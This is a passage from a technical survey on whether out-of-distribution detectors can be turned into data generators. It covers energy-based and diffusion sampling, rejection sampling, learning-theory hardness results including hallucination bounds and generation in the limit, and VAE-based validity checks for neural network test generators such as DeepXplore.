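Following this gradient lowers the energy of real images x and raises the energy of images x′ that the model generates. Each update runs 20 Langevin steps to produce new x′, usually starting from stored samples but 5% of the time from noise. It then adjusts the network to lower the scores of x′ relative to those of real images, while also training it to classify. This resembles the retraining that failed on MNIST, but it alternates between search and correction at every update instead of once per round.

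On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier of a similar design. Its samples had an FID of 38.4, compared with 25.5 for a GAN in the same comparison (lower is better). JEM's Inception score, which rewards images that a trained classifier recognises confidently and that cover many classes, was about 7.8, below the GAN's 8.59. It rose to 8.76 when calculated only on the tenth of the samples that JEM classified most confidently.

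The sampler also departed from the theory. With the step size that Grathwohl and colleagues used, the noise should have had a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they set it to 0.01. They acknowledge that the result no longer samples correctly from the model's distribution. It is closer to moving each sample toward a higher score with a little random noise added. They also noticed that stored samples almost always looked like frogs after few Langevin steps and like cars after many. A sampler that had reached the model's distribution would produce the same mix of classes however much longer it ran.

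The models also regularly diverged during training, and the researchers had to restart them with different settings. JEM shows that a classifier's score can generate recognisable images, but only after compute-intensive training that makes the score more accurate in the regions the sampler visits.

### Filtering the output of a generator

*Rejection sampling* goes back to guessing and checking, but draws its guesses from a proposal distribution that already resembles the data. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, use a trained GAN for both parts. The generator proposes an image x, and the program keeps it with probability

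p_real(x) / (M · p_G(x))

where M is the largest value of the ratio p_real/p_G. A GAN can't compute either density, but an ideal discriminator gives their ratio. If D̃(x) is its output before the final conversion to a probability, the ratio is exp(D̃(x)), so the program keeps x with probability exp(D̃(x) − D̃_max).

The random decision can correct wrong frequencies, which a membership test can't. The faulty ring program from the first section chose every radius equally often. Keeping each of its points with probability r/1.05, where r is the point's radius, discards about 5% of them and makes the rest exactly uniform.

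Larger errors in the generator require more proposals. For the generator that draws a seven once in every 1,000 images when the true share is one in ten, M is 100. The program keeps every seven and about 0.9% of the other digits, so it needs about 100 proposals for each image it keeps, but the digits come out in the right proportions. If the generator never draws a seven, filtering can't produce one.

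The exact rule was impractical for a real ImageNet GAN because 98.9% of the generated images had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000. Azadi and colleagues therefore added an adjustable constant that raises the acceptance rate but makes the output only approximate the target. FID still improved from 14.8 to below 14. On artificial data with 25 clusters, the share of good samples rose from 70% to 90%, while the average number of clusters in the output stayed at 24.8.

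*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) reports that researchers have since extended the idea to other generators, including normalizing flows. The discriminator remains a weak point. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses one in a similar way to improve approximate distributions of latent variables, and calls the discriminator's accuracy crucial to overall performance.

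### Following a gradient through many noise levels

Diffusion models solve the problem of separated regions by changing the distribution during sampling. Suppose every data point is either −1 or +1. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the density halfway between the two values is about 4 × 10⁻²² times the density at either peak, so a Langevin walk would practically never cross from one to the other. With a standard deviation of 1, the two peaks merge into a single hump. A sampler can therefore start at a high noise level, where it moves freely, and settle near one of the two values as the noise decreases.

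The network that predicts the noise in a diffusion model also supplies the gradient for this. If ε_θ(x, t) is the predicted noise at step t, then

s_t(x) = −ε_θ(x, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

approximates the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. (Researchers call this gradient the "score", which is different from a detector's score.) In this notation, the sampling step that Tewari derives becomes

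x_{t−1} = (x_t + β_t s_t(x_t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

where β_t is the amount of noise that the forward process adds at step t, z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its size. As in Langevin dynamics, each step follows a gradient and adds noise, but the gradient now belongs to a different distribution at each step.

A diffusion model is also easier to train than JEM. Training JEM to have accurate energy away from the data requires searching for samples from the imperfect model itself. For a diffusion model, those examples come from adding known amounts of noise to real images, which puts them roughly where the sampler will pass. An early model of this kind, by Song and Ermon, had an FID of 25.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with JEM's 38.4. The networks differed, so the noise levels may not account for the whole gap, but Grathwohl and colleagues themselves suggest the noise levels as one possible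 explanation for the Song and Ermon model's compelling results.

The drawback is that the network outputs only a gradient, not the density itself. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore found it unclear how such a model could be used for the tasks they had in mind for JEM, including detection.

### Which ingredient makes generation possible?

For images, the most effective addition to a detector has been a gradient that is accurate away from the data. It lets a sampler start from pure noise, without a real image or an existing generator. The result is only loosely a converted detector, because making the gradient accurate takes about as much work as training a generative model, and in diffusion, the generative model is trained by learning this gradient.

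A starting point is enough to generate new data with a detector when the accepted region is well connected and the detector makes few mistakes near that region. This can be proved for convex bodies, but it is doubtful for images, because a walk from a real image is more likely to produce variations on that image than a fair sample of the whole distribution. A proposal distribution is enough when it already covers the data, since the detector then only has to correct the frequencies and remove bad samples.

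An accept-or-reject rule supplies none of these by itself. A better detector isn't always enough either, since Naor proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some distributions even a program that computes exact probabilities can't be turned into an efficient sampler.

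## Is one of the two tasks provably harder than the other?

Learning theorists have proved that either task can be the harder one, depending on the distribution. Their results use stricter definitions than engineers do. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) considers distributions over strings of n bits and two kinds of program. An *evaluator* takes a string and returns its exact probability. A *sampler* (the paper calls it a generator) takes a string of fair coin tosses and returns a string that follows the distribution. Both must be efficient, meaning their size grows only polynomially with n. A learning algorithm receives samples from an unknown distribution and must produce an evaluator or a sampler whose distribution is within a small KL divergence of the unknown one.

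An evaluator gives much more information than a detector's yes or no, and anyone who has one can test perfectly whether an input is in the support by checking whether its probability is above zero. So if an evaluator isn't enough to build a sampler for some distribution, a perfect detector isn't enough either.

With unlimited computing time, the distinction disappears. Tewari gives the formula for turning a sampler g that uses r coin tosses into an evaluator:

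p(x) = (number of toss sequences b with g(b) = x) / 2ʳ

A program that can compute the probability of any string can also sample from the distribution. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, goes through all possible strings while adding up their probabilities, and returns the string at which the total passes that number. Conversely, a program can compute a string's probability from a sampler by running the sampler on every possible sequence of coin tosses and finding the fraction of runs that return the string. For a sampler that uses 100 coin tosses, this requires about 10³⁰ runs. Since each task can be done using the other given enough time, any proof that one is harder must be about computing time.

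### Easy to sample, hard to evaluate

Kearns and colleagues' example is a circuit of OR gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. A small version has three variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ and an extra bit z_ij for each pair of them. All six bits are fair coin tosses. For each pair, the circuit outputs two bits:

w_ij = z_ij and y_ij = z_ij OR x_i OR x_j

Drawing a sample takes six coin tosses and almost no computation. To find the probability of a particular output, suppose that w₁₂ and w₂₃ are 0, w₁₃ is 1 and all three y bits are 1. The w bits reveal the z bits. Because z₁₃ is 1, y₁₃ is 1 whatever the variables are. Because z₁₂ and z₂₃ are 0, the other two y bits are 1 only if

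(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₂ OR x₃)

This is a monotone 2-CNF formula, meaning that several conditions must all hold and each is an OR of two variables without any NOT. Five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy it: the four with x₂ = 1, and the one with x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₃ = 1. The z bits take the required values with probability 1/8, so the output has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. Anyone who knew this probability could multiply it by 64 to get the number of satisfying settings.

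The same construction works for any number of variables, and every monotone 2-CNF formula corresponds to one output of the circuit. With 100 variables, a sample takes 5,050 coin tosses, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings to check. Finding one satisfying setting is easy, because setting every variable to 1 always works. Counting all the satisfying settings is #P-complete, which means an efficient method would also count the solutions of every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Few theorists believe such a method exists, and without one the circuit has no efficient evaluator.

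Yet a learner can recover the circuit from its samples. A gate with k inputs outputs 0 with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the learner can work out k from the share of zeros. In the small circuit, y₁₂ is 0 in one sample out of 8, so it has three inputs. In one sample out of 32, y₁₂ and y₂₃ are both 0, so together they have five different inputs instead of six and must share one. Kearns and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such counts can rebuild the whole circuit exactly, apart from the names of the hidden bits. The algorithm is efficient as long as each gate has few inputs.

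This example separates sampling from computing probabilities, but it doesn't make detection hard. A detector can test whether the circuit can produce a given string by setting to 0 every input of each gate that should output 0, setting all other inputs to 1, and checking whether the remaining gates output 1. This test detects the support perfectly, even though the exact probabilities probably can't be computed efficiently.

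### Easy to evaluate, hard to sample

Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* gives an example of the reverse, a class of distributions that an algorithm can efficiently learn to evaluate but for which nobody can feasibly construct even an approximate sampler. As Tewari describes it, anyone can compute the probability of any outcome from public information, but producing a new valid outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function without its secret key. The result therefore assumes that this inversion is infeasible.

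Digital signatures can give a distribution that is easy to evaluate but hard to sample from. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Suppose that every 256-bit message has exactly one valid signature, and that each sample is a uniformly random message with its signature attached. An evaluator checks the signature and returns 2⁻²⁵⁶ if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. But drawing a new sample without the secret key means forging a signature. Training on a thousand signed messages doesn't help, because a program without the key can only repeat them.

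The owner of the secret key can still sample from this distribution. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, study sets that nobody could sample efficiently. An "explicit evasive set" has more than polynomially many members and a small circuit that decides membership. An efficient sampler may output a limited number of these members, since it can always store some, but it almost never outputs any others.

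This is the closest theoretical match to a detector that can't be turned into a source of new data, but the existence of such sets is still a conjecture. Blanc and colleagues show that proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. As evidence for the conjecture, they prove that it holds in an idealised setting where every program can query the same random function.

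### Learning to create and learning to appreciate

Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, notes that examples like those of Naor and of Kearns and colleagues give conflicting evidence about which task is harder. Xiao therefore compares learning problems for all circuits up to a given size, rather than for one specially chosen class.

In "learning to appreciate", an algorithm receives examples labelled by a hidden rule, such as pieces of music marked as pleasing or not, and must label new ones. In "learning to create", it receives unlabelled examples, such as pieces by Beethoven, and must build a sampler that produces more like them. Xiao proves that if an efficient algorithm could learn to create for all circuits of a given size, another could learn to appreciate for all of them, provided the examples come from an efficient process. Creating is therefore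 at least as hard as appreciating in this general setting.

The proof treats each piece of music and its label as one data point. The algorithm that learns to create can then build a circuit C that turns coin tosses into labelled pieces. The same algorithm could also be used to run any efficient circuit backwards. To label a new piece, a program would run C backwards to find coin tosses that produce that piece, then read off the label that C attaches to it.

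Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Xiao shows that the order reverses for some narrower classes, where creating is easy and appreciating is hard. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to most out-of-distribution detectors, because an algorithm that learns to appreciate sees labelled examples of both kinds, whereas a detector usually sees only in-distribution data.

### Knowing the formula without being able to sample

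Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, prove a similar gap for a much more familiar kind of distribution. An Ising model, originally a model of magnets, assigns probabilities to n variables that each equal −1 or +1:

p(x) ∝ exp(½ xᵀJx + hᵀx)

The matrix J describes how strongly each pair of variables tends to agree or disagree, and the vector h describes which value each variable favours. As with an energy-based model, knowing J and h is enough to calculate how much more probable one configuration is than another, but not necessarily the probabilities themselves.

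The difficulty of sampling depends on the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J, which measures the overall strength of the interactions. For two variables with J₁₂ = 0.5 and h = 0, the difference is 1 and the variables agree 73% of the time. Earlier algorithms can efficiently learn to sample when the difference is below 1. Risteski and Vuong show that for any limit above 1, however close, there are families of Ising models within that limit on which every efficient learner fails, even when given J and h exactly, along with polynomially many samples. Learning J and h from samples is easy for the same models.

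Their proof builds the procedure for checking digital signatures into J and h, so that producing a new typical configuration would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that finding gᵃᵇ from g, gᵃ and gᵇ is hard in certain mathematical groups (the computational Diffie–Hellman problem). Almost all of an efficient learner's output must therefore either repeat signed messages from the training data or have negligible probability under the true model. Risteski and Vuong call these failures memorization and hallucination.

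An efficient program with access to the training data can distinguish the learner's output from real samples. This isn't possible for every hard distribution. Risteski and Vuong describe an older example by Kearns and colleagues in which the second half of each string is a pseudorandom function of the first half. Random strings look the same as real samples to anyone who doesn't know the function, though nearly all random strings are impossible under the true distribution.

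The Ising result limits the methods for generating data from a detector. Even with some real examples to start from and an exact formula for comparing any two configurations, a sampler may have no efficient way to reach the rest of the distribution. Sampling can also be the easier task. Risteski and Vuong cite work by Koehler and colleagues on Ising models for which learning to sample is easier than learning the parameters.

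### How often a model must produce something invalid

Avoiding invalid output is a less demanding goal than matching a distribution. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) relate a language model's rate of invalid output to its accuracy as a detector of invalid text. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts V and errors E, and assume that the training distribution p contains no errors. The model's error rate is err = p̂(E), where p̂ is the distribution of its output.

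They turn the model into a detector by accepting a text x if p̂(x) > 1/|E|. To test it, they draw half of the texts from p and half uniformly from E. The share that it misclassifies is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then every model satisfies

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts the detector accepts. δ measures how much the frequency of texts from A in the model's output differs from their frequency in the training distribution. The test mixture is essentially the one Steinwart and colleagues use to turn detection into classification, with a fair coin and with random errors as the artificial examples.

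For example, suppose that the valid texts are the birthdays of 1,000 people, one per person, and the errors are the 364 wrong dates for each person. The model has learned 500 of the birthdays and chooses uniformly among the 365 dates for everyone else. It gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/1,000 and each possible date for the other people a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The detector therefore rejects the 500 true birthdays that the model hasn't learned and makes no other mistakes, so err_iiv is 25%. The model produces learned birthdays half of the time, and they make up half of the training distribution, so δ is 0. The bound is 50% − 0.3% = 49.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 49.9%.

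The model could avoid all errors by mentioning only the 500 people whose birthdays it knows. Then δ would be 0.5, and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. But ordinary pretraining discourages leaving out half of the people. To show this, Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a common factor and rescaling the total to 1. The slope of the training loss with respect to that factor has size δ, so whenever δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. A flexible model should therefore end pretraining with a small δ. Later training can change this, and Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make such errors.

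They also prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If that share is 20% and δ is 0, the full formula gives a minimum error rate on birthdays of about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million.

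The detector in the bound is the model itself, used with a threshold. A separate detector with access to other information, such as a register of births, could do better. So even when the bound rules out an accurate generator, it may still be possible to check the generator's output.

### Producing valid strings without identifying the source

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask what is possible without any assumptions about probability. In their setting, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses a language K from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, … and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each string, an algorithm must output a string it hasn't been shown. It can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but nobody tells it which candidate is K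 or whether its outputs belong to K. The algorithm "generates in the limit" if, after some finite step, all its outputs belong to K.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of languages. The result is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying K is impossible for most lists.

For example, K might be a sequence of equally spaced integers that continues forever in one direction or in both. If the adversary reveals 7 and 12, then 17, 22, 27 and so on must also belong to K. The algorithm can keep producing valid numbers without knowing whether K contains every integer or only every fifth one. But the adversary can make any algorithm that tries to identify K change its answer infinitely often. Identifying K would provide a perfect yes-or-no test of validity, so in this setting an algorithm can generate valid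 numbers even though perfect detection is impossible.

For a general list, an obvious strategy is to use the first candidate that contains all the strings revealed so far. This fails if that candidate contains K and other strings as well, because no string from K will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution is to look for smaller candidates:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that lack a string already revealed.
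2. Call a remaining candidate *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it in the list.
3. Output an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

Suppose L₁ is the positive integers, L₂ the even ones and L₃ the multiples of four, and K is L₂. If the adversary starts with 4, 8 and 12, all three candidates are critical, so the algorithm outputs 16 from L₃. This is valid, though L₃ is the wrong language. Once the adversary reveals 6, L₃ drops out and the algorithm uses L₂. In general, if a candidate listed before K doesn't contain all of K, the adversary eventually reveals a string it lacks, and it drops out. Once all such candidates have dropped out, K is critical, and any critical candidate after it is a subset of K, so the outputs are valid.

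However, the algorithm may never cover more than a small part of K. A longer list could include, for every finite set of even numbers, a candidate that contains those numbers and otherwise only multiples of a million. One of these candidates would always fit what the adversary had revealed so far, so the algorithm might produce multiples of a million forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse and asked whether an algorithm must sacrifice breadth to guarantee validity.

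*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies models trained on random examples instead of examples chosen by an adversary. It requires that, as the examples accumulate, the model can output every unseen string of K and nothing outside K. The paper shows that, for most lists, no algorithm can achieve this if it produces models from a large class that includes next-word predictors. The intuition is that if we can work out which strings a model is able to output, a model that could output exactly the strings of K would let us identify K, which is usually impossible from examples of K alone.

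If the algorithm also receives strings labelled as outside K, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply such examples to language models. Learning to generate with full breadth can therefore require a judge of validity, even where valid generation alone does not.

### What this means for trained networks

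The results based on cryptography rule out a universal method for turning detectors into samplers, but not a method that works on photographs or handwriting. Nobody has proved that ordinary images are hard to sample in the way those results require, and the quality of diffusion models suggests that much of the structure in such images is learnable. Some images do depend on the kind of secret used in the proofs. A model trained on pictures of digitally signed tickets could learn to draw convincing square barcodes, but a scanner would reject every new one unless the model could forge signatures.

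The OR-gate example shows that a good sampler can lack a practical way to compute probabilities, so better engineering may not be able to fix the lack of a density in GANs. The example doesn't prove that the density of any particular GAN is hard to approximate.

Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to any model, including a trained network, but it is often uninformative for images. If E contains every image that isn't a digit, then random errors are nearly all static, which is easy to reject, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero. The bound is useful only if someone chooses a set of "plausible" images small enough that the errors resemble digits.

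Generation in the limit has a different practical weakness. For an infinite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem sets no limit on how many strings the algorithm must see before its outputs become reliable, and the algorithm can't tell when it has reached that point. Tewari reports that for other methods, the number of distinct examples needed depends on K but not on the order in which they appear. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that no algorithm can guarantee a number that is independent of order if it can only check whether strings belong to particular candidates.

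The impossibility of combining validity with full breadth is also less restrictive than it sounds, because the theorem treats a model as invalid if it can output even one invalid string. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that language models commonly give every string a positive probability, so they can produce every valid string but are also certain to make some errors. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that can produce every string of K and outputs an invalid one only once in a billion attempts.

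## Why does testing a neural network need both?

A useful test input has to be new, because developers already know how their network does on the images they have. It also has to be valid, because a failure on static is little evidence of how well a network reads digits, and it has to be able to expose a fault. A generative model supplies new inputs, but some are invalid, and sampling doesn't identify which. An out-of-distribution detector can help identify the invalid ones, but it doesn't supply any inputs. Neither model directly shows which inputs the network under test gets wrong, so a tester also has to run that network.

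Testing a neural network requires a source of inputs and a way to judge whether they are valid, but neither has to be a trained model. A program can make new images by altering the pixels of old ones, and a person can check the results. But Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a program that makes small changes to existing images may never get far from them, which leaves many other valid inputs untested. A generative model can propose inputs further from the existing ones. A person also can't check a million images, and a detector can reduce the number they have to check.

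### From a new image to a fault

A tester of the digit reader might work in four steps:

1. *Proposal.* A program produces a candidate image, either by changing an existing digit or by sampling from a generative model.
2. *Validity check.* A detector scores the candidate and rejects it if the score is below a threshold.
3. *Failure check.* The tester runs the network and compares its answer with the expected label.
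4. *Human triage.* A person looks at the remaining failures and decides which ones are faults worth fixing.

The failure check is hard because a new image has no label. Most test generators use the label of the image they started from and assume that their changes haven't altered it. This assumption fails for the altered four from the first section, whose top has closed to make a nine. Another solution is to run several networks trained for the same task and count a failure whenever their answers differ. This needs no label, but it misses any fault that all the networks share. If they all classify a crossed seven as a four, the program reports no failure.

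A rough calculation shows how much the validity check matters. Suppose a program proposes 10,000 images, of which 4,000 are invalid, and the network fails on 1% of the valid images and half of the invalid ones. Without a validity check, a person must check 2,060 failures to find 60 real ones. A detector that rejects 95% of the invalid images and 5% of the valid ones would leave 157 failures, 57 of them real. But the vision-language detector from the second section accepted about 60% of the outside images on some near datasets. At that rate, 1,257 failures would remain, fewer than one in twenty of them real. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume the detector is equally likely to reject any valid image. It will probably reject more of the unusual ones, which the network is also more likely to get wrong.

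Invalid failures can also affect repairs, since developers often retrain a network on the inputs it got wrong. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) ran 451 experiment configurations with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Accounting for the data distribution in both testing and retraining outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

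### Three test generators on eight networks

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how many invalid inputs existing test generators produce. They used four networks for MNIST and four for SVHN, the photographs of house numbers. All eight networks were accurate, scoring between 94.7% and 99.1% on ordinary test images. The three test generators work in different ways:

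- DeepXplore changes an image step by step until several networks disagree about it. It can make the whole image lighter or darker ("lighting"), change the pixels inside one small rectangle ("occlusion") or darken several tiny patches ("blackout").
- DLFuzz adds a little noise to an image, keeps the result close to the original and needs only one network.
- DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic reasoning to find inputs that activate particular neurons.

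*DeepXplore* (2017) presents the three kinds of change as constraints that keep the tests realistic. Occlusion represents something blocking part of a camera, and blackout represents dirt on the lens. But the program never checks whether the changed input still resembles the training data.

Dola and colleagues checked this with a VAE trained on the same data as the networks. They scored each test by its reconstruction probability, described in the fourth section, and rejected tests below a threshold. To represent invalid inputs, they used FashionMNIST clothing images for the MNIST networks and CIFAR-10 photographs for the SVHN networks. They set each threshold at the value that best separated the valid and invalid datasets. At these thresholds, the MNIST detector rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of clothing images. The SVHN detector rejected 2.4% of real house numbers and accepted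 6.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

The VAE rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, but the rate ranged from under 1% to 100%. It rejected every test from DeepConcolic, which started from a single image and ran for up to 12 hours. For DLFuzz, it rejected between 36% and 46% of tests on three of the MNIST networks, under 1% on the fourth, and between 9% and 20% on the SVHN networks. For DeepXplore on MNIST, it rejected over 90% of the occlusion tests and under 1% of the blackout tests. It rejected 94% and 63% of the lighting tests on two MNIST networks and under 1% on the other two.

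The black background of MNIST images probably explains much of this. Blackout only darkens pixels, so it can't affect a background that is already black. Lighting can turn the whole background grey, which never happens in MNIST. On SVHN, where backgrounds vary in colour and brightness, lighting instead produced fewer invalid tests on average than blackout. A change that is realistic for one dataset can therefore be unrealistic for another, so a fixed list of permitted changes is a poor substitute for checking the resulting images.

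### Why invalid inputs inflate coverage

Software testers use coverage to judge how thorough a set of tests is. For ordinary programs, a common measure is the share of statements that the tests execute. For neural networks, *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold on at least one test. If a network has eight neurons and a photograph of a car pushes five of them above the threshold, that photograph gives 62.5% coverage.

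Ordinary programs often check their input first. A square-root function can reject a negative number, so a test with a negative number only exercises the checking and error-handling code. A neural network has no separate part for rejecting inputs. In a digit classifier, images of static and letters pass through the same neurons as digits, and neuron coverage counts them the same way.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with a small MNIST network with 52 neurons. The first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, and the first 100 invalid tests activated 35. Together they activated 42, so adding the invalid tests raised coverage from 69% to 81%. A tester who aims for high coverage would therefore want to keep the invalid tests.

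They also measured three finer criteria, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as well. All three start from the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides that range into k equal parts and counts how many the tests reach. Dola and colleagues used k = 100.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* gives each neuron two further regions, one below the lowest value and one above the highest, and measures the share of these regions that at least one test reaches.
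- *Strong neuron activation coverage* does the same for the upper regions only.

Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage reward tests that produce neuron activations outside the range seen on the training data. Out-of-distribution images are an obvious way to produce such activations, so these criteria can encourage invalid tests.

Eight networks, three generators and four criteria gave 96 comparisons between valid and invalid tests. In 72% of them, the invalid tests had at least as much coverage as the valid ones. In a quarter of all cases, adding the invalid tests raised total coverage by more than 10%.

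The 72% needs some care because DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, so all 32 of its comparisons count toward that figure by default. The invalid tests did at least as well in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore but only 11 of 32 for DLFuzz, and five of those 11 were ties at zero. The sets also differed in size, and larger sets tend to have higher coverage. On some networks, DeepXplore produced far more invalid tests than valid ones. The comparison between two sets of 100 is fairer and still supports the main point that coverage can't be used to distinguish valid tests from invalid ones.

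Coverage may have problems even when every test is valid. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) notes that a few inputs usually reach high neuron coverage, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) removes out-of-distribution inputs with a separate detector, then measures coverage by counting combinations of features learned by a VAE instead of active neurons.

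### Putting validity into the search

Filtering removes invalid tests but doesn't produce more valid ones. Dola and colleagues therefore added the VAE's score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises. Suppose several networks all assign class c to a starting image. DeepXplore picks one of them, network j, and tries to change its answer while the others keep theirs. With the VAE, the full objective is

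J(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x) + λ p(x | μ, σ)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The last term is the VAE's reconstruction probability, computed here from a single latent vector. The decoder turns that vector into a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ balance the goals.

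Suppose three networks each give a seven a probability of 0.9, and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms add up to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change to the image brings the probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the sum rises to 1.4, so the search favours that change. But if the change also leaves grey smears in the background, the VAE's term falls, and if λ is large enough, the search looks for a different change. If λ is too large, the search just makes the image more typical instead of looking for failures. Dola and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the best.

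At each step, the program computes the gradient of J, adjusts it to satisfy the lighting, occlusion or blackout constraint, and moves the image a short distance in that direction. If the networks now disagree, it checks whether the reconstruction probability is above the threshold. The search stops at the first image that passes both checks, or after 30 steps.

Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without the VAE's term on the same 200 starting images per dataset, three times each. To make the comparison fair, they applied the VAE's threshold to both versions. In the table, "accepted" counts the images the VAE classified as valid, out of all those it checked because the networks disagreed about them.

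| Network | DeepXplore alone: accepted | Minutes | With the VAE's term: accepted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 1 of 1,832 | 104 | 29 of 882 | 97 |
| MNIST 2 | 3 of 1,812 | 103 | 54 of 413 | 74 |
| MNIST 3 | 3 of 1,587 | 97 | 56 of 200 | 60 |
| MNIST 4 | 29 of 375 | 47 | 52 of 52 | 55 |
| SVHN 1 | 12 of 47 | 65 | 17 of 27 | 97 |
| SVHN 2 | 9 of 60 | 67 | 20 of 28 | 98 |
| SVHN 3 | 11 of 80 | 70 | 21 of 29 | 90 |
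| SVHN 4 | 53 of 446 | 131 | 83 of 219 | 144 |

Dola and colleagues report 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, with neuron coverage at least equivalent on all eight networks. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. (The totals in the table give 5.3 and 1.7 times as many tests, and a fall from 5.6 to 2.2 minutes, so the relative gains are similar.)

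Most of the gain on MNIST comes from the three networks on which DeepXplore alone found almost no valid tests. On the fourth, the number of valid tests rose by a factor of 1.8, similar to the increase on SVHN. Because the VAE takes time to run, adding its term to the search increased the total time on five of the eight networks. The search still took less time per valid test, because it wasted fewer steps on images that the VAE would later reject.

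The search still needed a final check after the term was added. Across all eight networks, the VAE accepted about 2% of the images it checked from DeepXplore alone and 18% from the new search. The program discards the images the VAE rejects, so the final suite contains only valid tests.

About 79% of the searches with the VAE's term ended without a valid test. The networks may still be wrong on some valid images near those starting points, since 30 steps of gradient ascent can easily miss them. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) makes the general point that distribution-aware testing can find more meaningful faults but can't guarantee that a network is safe.

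### The same VAE guided the search and judged the results

If the VAE scores an invalid image too highly, the search moves towards that image and the final check accepts it. A low error rate on ordinary data does little to prevent this, because a search guided by a score can find the rare inputs that are scored wrongly, as the fifth section described. The experiment therefore shows that the search got better at finding images the VAE accepts. Many of the extra tests may well be valid digits, but their number doesn't establish that. Dola and colleagues do state that they measure validity relative to the VAE.

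They also used a second detector, an autoregressive model called PixelCNN++, to recheck the output of the three original generators, but not the tests from their own search. Both detectors rejected every DeepConcolic test, but their results for DLFuzz differed sharply. On MNIST, PixelCNN++ rejected every DLFuzz test, including those for the fourth network, more than 99% of which the VAE had accepted. On SVHN it rejected more than 60%, compared with the VAE's 9% to 20%. The 42% average therefore depends partly on the choice of the VAE as the detector.

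The calibration results gave no sign of the disagreement over DLFuzz. On MNIST, both detectors had an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall) of 0.99 out of 1. But that score only measures how well they separate digits from clothing, which is easy. A digit with faint noise in the background is much closer to an ordinary digit than clothing is, and the calibration data contained nothing like it. Ahmed and Courville question the practical relevance of using a different dataset as the outside data in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, and the DLFuzz disagreement is a good example of why.

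PixelCNN++ may model the distribution correctly and still classify valid images as invalid. MNIST backgrounds are uniformly black, so even faint noise in them could be nearly impossible under the data distribution, but people can still read the digit. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people accepted as valid all the DLFuzz digits on which they agreed, while a VAE validator of the same design accepted only 37%.

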